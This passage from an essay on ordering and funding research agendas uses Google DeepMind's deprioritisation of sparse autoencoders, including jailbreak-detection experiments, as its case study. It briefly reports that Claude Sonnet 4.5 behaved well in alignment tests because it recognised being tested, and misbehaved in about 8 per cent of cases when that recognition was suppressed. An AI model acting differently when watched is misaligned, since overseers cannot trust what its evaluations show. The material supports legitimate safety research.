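The team should therefore follow the rule given earlier for agendas that need each other, and start with the part that has the highest probability of failure per unit of cost. The same rule works for projects with more than two parts. Swapping two neighbouring parts doesn't change what the team expects to spend on the other parts, so if the part with the lower ratio comes first, swapping the two lowers the total expected cost. Steinhardt writes that, with more than two parts, comparing the expected savings directly requires checking every possible order. The swapping argument makes this unnecessary, at least if the parts are independent and the team can take them in any order.

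In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 10 per cent chance of failure, while a hard task takes 4 hours and has a 60 per cent chance. The failure probabilities per hour are 0.2 and 0.15, so the easy task goes first. Steinhardt also considers the case where a task can fail at any moment. The failure rates are then about 0.21 an hour for the easy task and 0.23 for the hard one, which reverses the order. The rule is the same, but the expected times are shorter. A team that abandons the hard task as soon as it fails will spend about 2.6 hours on it on average, not 4.

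The order can decide whether a project is worth starting at all. Suppose a team wants to build a monitor that detects deception by AI models, and all three parts of the project must succeed:

| Part | Cost | Chance of failure | Failure probability per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect a full set of labelled examples | 6 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Show that the monitor works on a new model | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
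| Make the monitor cheap enough to run all the time | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The project has a 0.36 chance of success. Its expected cost is 8.3 if the team tackles the parts in order from least to most likely to fail, and 4.9 if it follows the ratios in the last column. With a prize of 20, the expected benefit is 7.2, so of these two orders, only the second makes the project worth funding. In that order, its reservation price is about 6.4.

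The team needs some examples before it can test the monitor, but it may not need the full set. Steinhardt calls preliminary checks "de-risking", and suggests looking at a few thousand examples from a large dataset before setting it all up. He also suggests replacing a difficult component with a version that cheats, for instance by using information the real component won't have. If the system still performs badly, the team can drop the project without building the real component.

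Failure probabilities are hard to estimate, and a failed attempt may show little about the idea behind it. Steinhardt warns that an experiment may have tested only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out an approach, so he asks why each attempt failed and whether other versions would fail for the same reason.

### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind faced this problem with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break a model's internal activity into more readable parts. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping for a method that could make any internal state of a model interpretable. It later wrote that it had learned little in the first six months about whether this hope was justified. The team measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct a model's activity from a small number of parts, but nobody knew how accurate the reconstruction had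 to be for the SAE to be useful.

In March 2025, the team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) reported using SAEs for a practical task, detecting requests with harmful intent. These included requests disguised by "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. They compared this method with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity. They expected a classifier based on a few readable parts to ignore accidental patterns in the training data, and so cope better with unfamiliar jailbreaks. They trained on about 4,000 examples and tested on 3,850 from different sources.

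| Classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | Nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks |
| One part found by the SAE | Much worse, even on the training examples |
| About 20 parts found by the SAE | Good on familiar kinds of example, distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | Significantly worse than the ordinary linear probe on unfamiliar examples |

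The last result suggests that the SAE was discarding information that the task needed. The team checked whether a poor SAE was to blame, but further training on chat data closed only about half of the gap. SAEs did help them spot formatting differences that a classifier could have relied on instead of learning the task. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on that kind of problem with simpler methods.

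Smith and colleagues found their own result disheartening, but did not think it was enough on its own to justify a change of direction. They also cited negative results from three parallel projects, on other forms of probing, making models forget information, and steering models' behaviour. They reasoned that if SAEs were a major advance, a convincing use for them should not be so hard to find. They therefore gave basic SAE research lower priority and planned to explore other subjects, such as comparing the internals of related models and studying models trained to deceive.

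The team kept supplying the existing kind of SAE after it stopped investing in better ones for its own purposes. In December 2025 it released a large set of SAEs and similar tools for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms that basic research on SAEs was still a low priority for the team, which hoped other researchers would find the tools useful.

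Later evidence on the decision is mixed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in a set of alignment tests because it recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed this recognition by altering the model's internal activity, it misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. According to Google DeepMind, no method, including SAEs, worked better than one derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests of four SAE designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, despite accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. This supports the team's doubts about measuring progress by reconstruction. But Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes SAEs as a valuable tool and reports work on a new version.

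### The threshold that the decision implied

For a single task, Smith and colleagues' standard is that an SAE deserves further work if it beats the linear probe, or comes close to it while working in a substantially different way. They don't define "close" numerically.

The team judged the whole agenda by a different standard, comparing its usefulness with the effort the field spent on it, as an index requires. They still thought SAEs were useful, but not useful enough to justify so much effort.

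The team gave no probabilities, but invented ones can show why one bad result might not be enough when several would be. Suppose there was an even chance that SAEs were a major advance, and that each practical test had a 0.6 chance of a good result if they were and a 0.1 chance if they weren't. Suppose also that a major advance would yield 1 a quarter and anything less would yield nothing, that γ is 0.9, and that one more quarter would settle the question. The last assumption is generous to SAEs, since a real quarter would probably settle less.

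| Independent negative results | Chance that SAEs are a major advance | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.28 |

If another agenda offered a guaranteed 0.5 a quarter, the team should continue after one or two negative results and leave after the third, when the chance of a major advance falls below the model's threshold of 9 per cent. A team with a better alternative should leave sooner, so Anthropic could reasonably continue with SAEs if its alternatives were worse than Google DeepMind's, even if the two agreed about the evidence.

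The calculation treats the negative results as independent, but they may not have been. Nanda and Rajamanoharan also co-wrote the parallel probing study with Kantamneni and colleagues. A flaw in the idea behind both experiments would weaken both results.

Marks, whose group ran the auditing exercise with the planted flaw, thought the probing experiment was flawed. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not have produced a better classifier, so the experiment provided little evidence about SAEs in particular. Nanda replied that a useful tool ought to work on tasks people care about, and that he would have accepted slightly worse performance, but not such a large gap. If Marks is right, the two probing results should be given very little weight. That would leave two negative results in the table and an index of 0.66, so the team should have continued. The actual decision also rested on known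 technical defects in SAEs, which Marks accepted as evidence against them.

Smith and colleagues said they might return to SAEs if someone made significant progress on the main defects, or if they found a particularly promising direction. Other groups are still working on SAEs, so the team has to check on their progress occasionally.

### Setting the terms of a tranche

A funder can apply the same reasoning before awarding a grant, starting by naming the sure alternative. For a method, this is the best simple technique for the same task, and for the whole grant, it is the next-best use of the money. An agenda can pass the first comparison and fail the second, for example if its method works slightly better than the simple technique on a problem that hardly matters.

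The simple technique used for comparison has to be a strong one. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising early results for SAEs repeatedly misled the team. The improvements disappeared when the team tried hard to find a good method to compare SAEs with, even though it wanted SAEs to do better. A funder could pay someone outside the team to improve the rival method before the review.

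The funder and the team should then agree on a result that would stop the work, because there is no point in paying for a review if no plausible result would do so. For SAEs, they might have agreed to stop unless the tool came within two percentage points of a linear probe on at least one of three tasks. If an advocate such as Marks had helped choose the tasks, there would have been less to argue about afterwards.

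More frequent reviews are not always better. Suppose an agenda costs 4 a year for two years and has a 0.6 chance of proving unpromising, which would be clear after the first year. A review at that point costs 0.5 in staff time and saves 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 on average. An additional review after six months, when half of the unpromising cases would be recognisable, has a 0.3 chance of saving the next half-year's funding of 2 and the later review's cost of 0.5. That is an average saving of 0.75, or only 0.25 after subtracting the additional review's own cost of 0.5. It makes more sense to hold reviews when informative results are due than at fixed intervals.

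A theory of impact can change at a review without anything having gone wrong. But if the team can always replace a failed theory with a new one, no result will end the grant. A funder could treat a substantially different theory as a new agenda, with its own estimates of the prize and the chance of success, and compare it with the other candidates. The team's existing tools and knowledge would still count in the new agenda's favour, because they lower its remaining cost.

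### An exploration budget

A separate exploration budget is useful for things the Gittins index leaves out, such as agendas nobody has thought of yet and results that bear on several agendas. It could also pay for reviewing an agenda the funder shelved after one bad quarter.

Some evidence suggests that exploration helps. *Exploit or Explore?*, an earlier version of Zhuo's study of protein laboratories, used simulations to estimate that the labs' output and citations would have fallen substantially without exploration. In the later version, however, the California lab would have done better with the greedy rule than with its own.

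A funder can estimate when further exploration stops being worthwhile, although no general theorem gives the right share of a budget to spend on it. Suppose an exploratory grant costs 1 and has a 10 per cent chance of uncovering an agenda worth 30 more than the best one already listed. Suppose also that the funder can pursue only one such agenda and awards all the exploratory grants at the same time. The first grant adds 3 on average. Each further grant adds less, because another grant may also uncover such an agenda. The eleventh adds 1.05 and the twelfth adds 0.94, which is less than its cost, so the funder should award eleven.

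With a 5 per cent chance of success, the number falls to eight, and with a 3 per cent chance no exploratory grant is worth its cost. The budget therefore depends heavily on how often exploration succeeds. A funder could award these grants without asking for a theory of impact, but should require a short report from every recipient, including those who found nothing, because it needs these reports to estimate the success rate for the next round.
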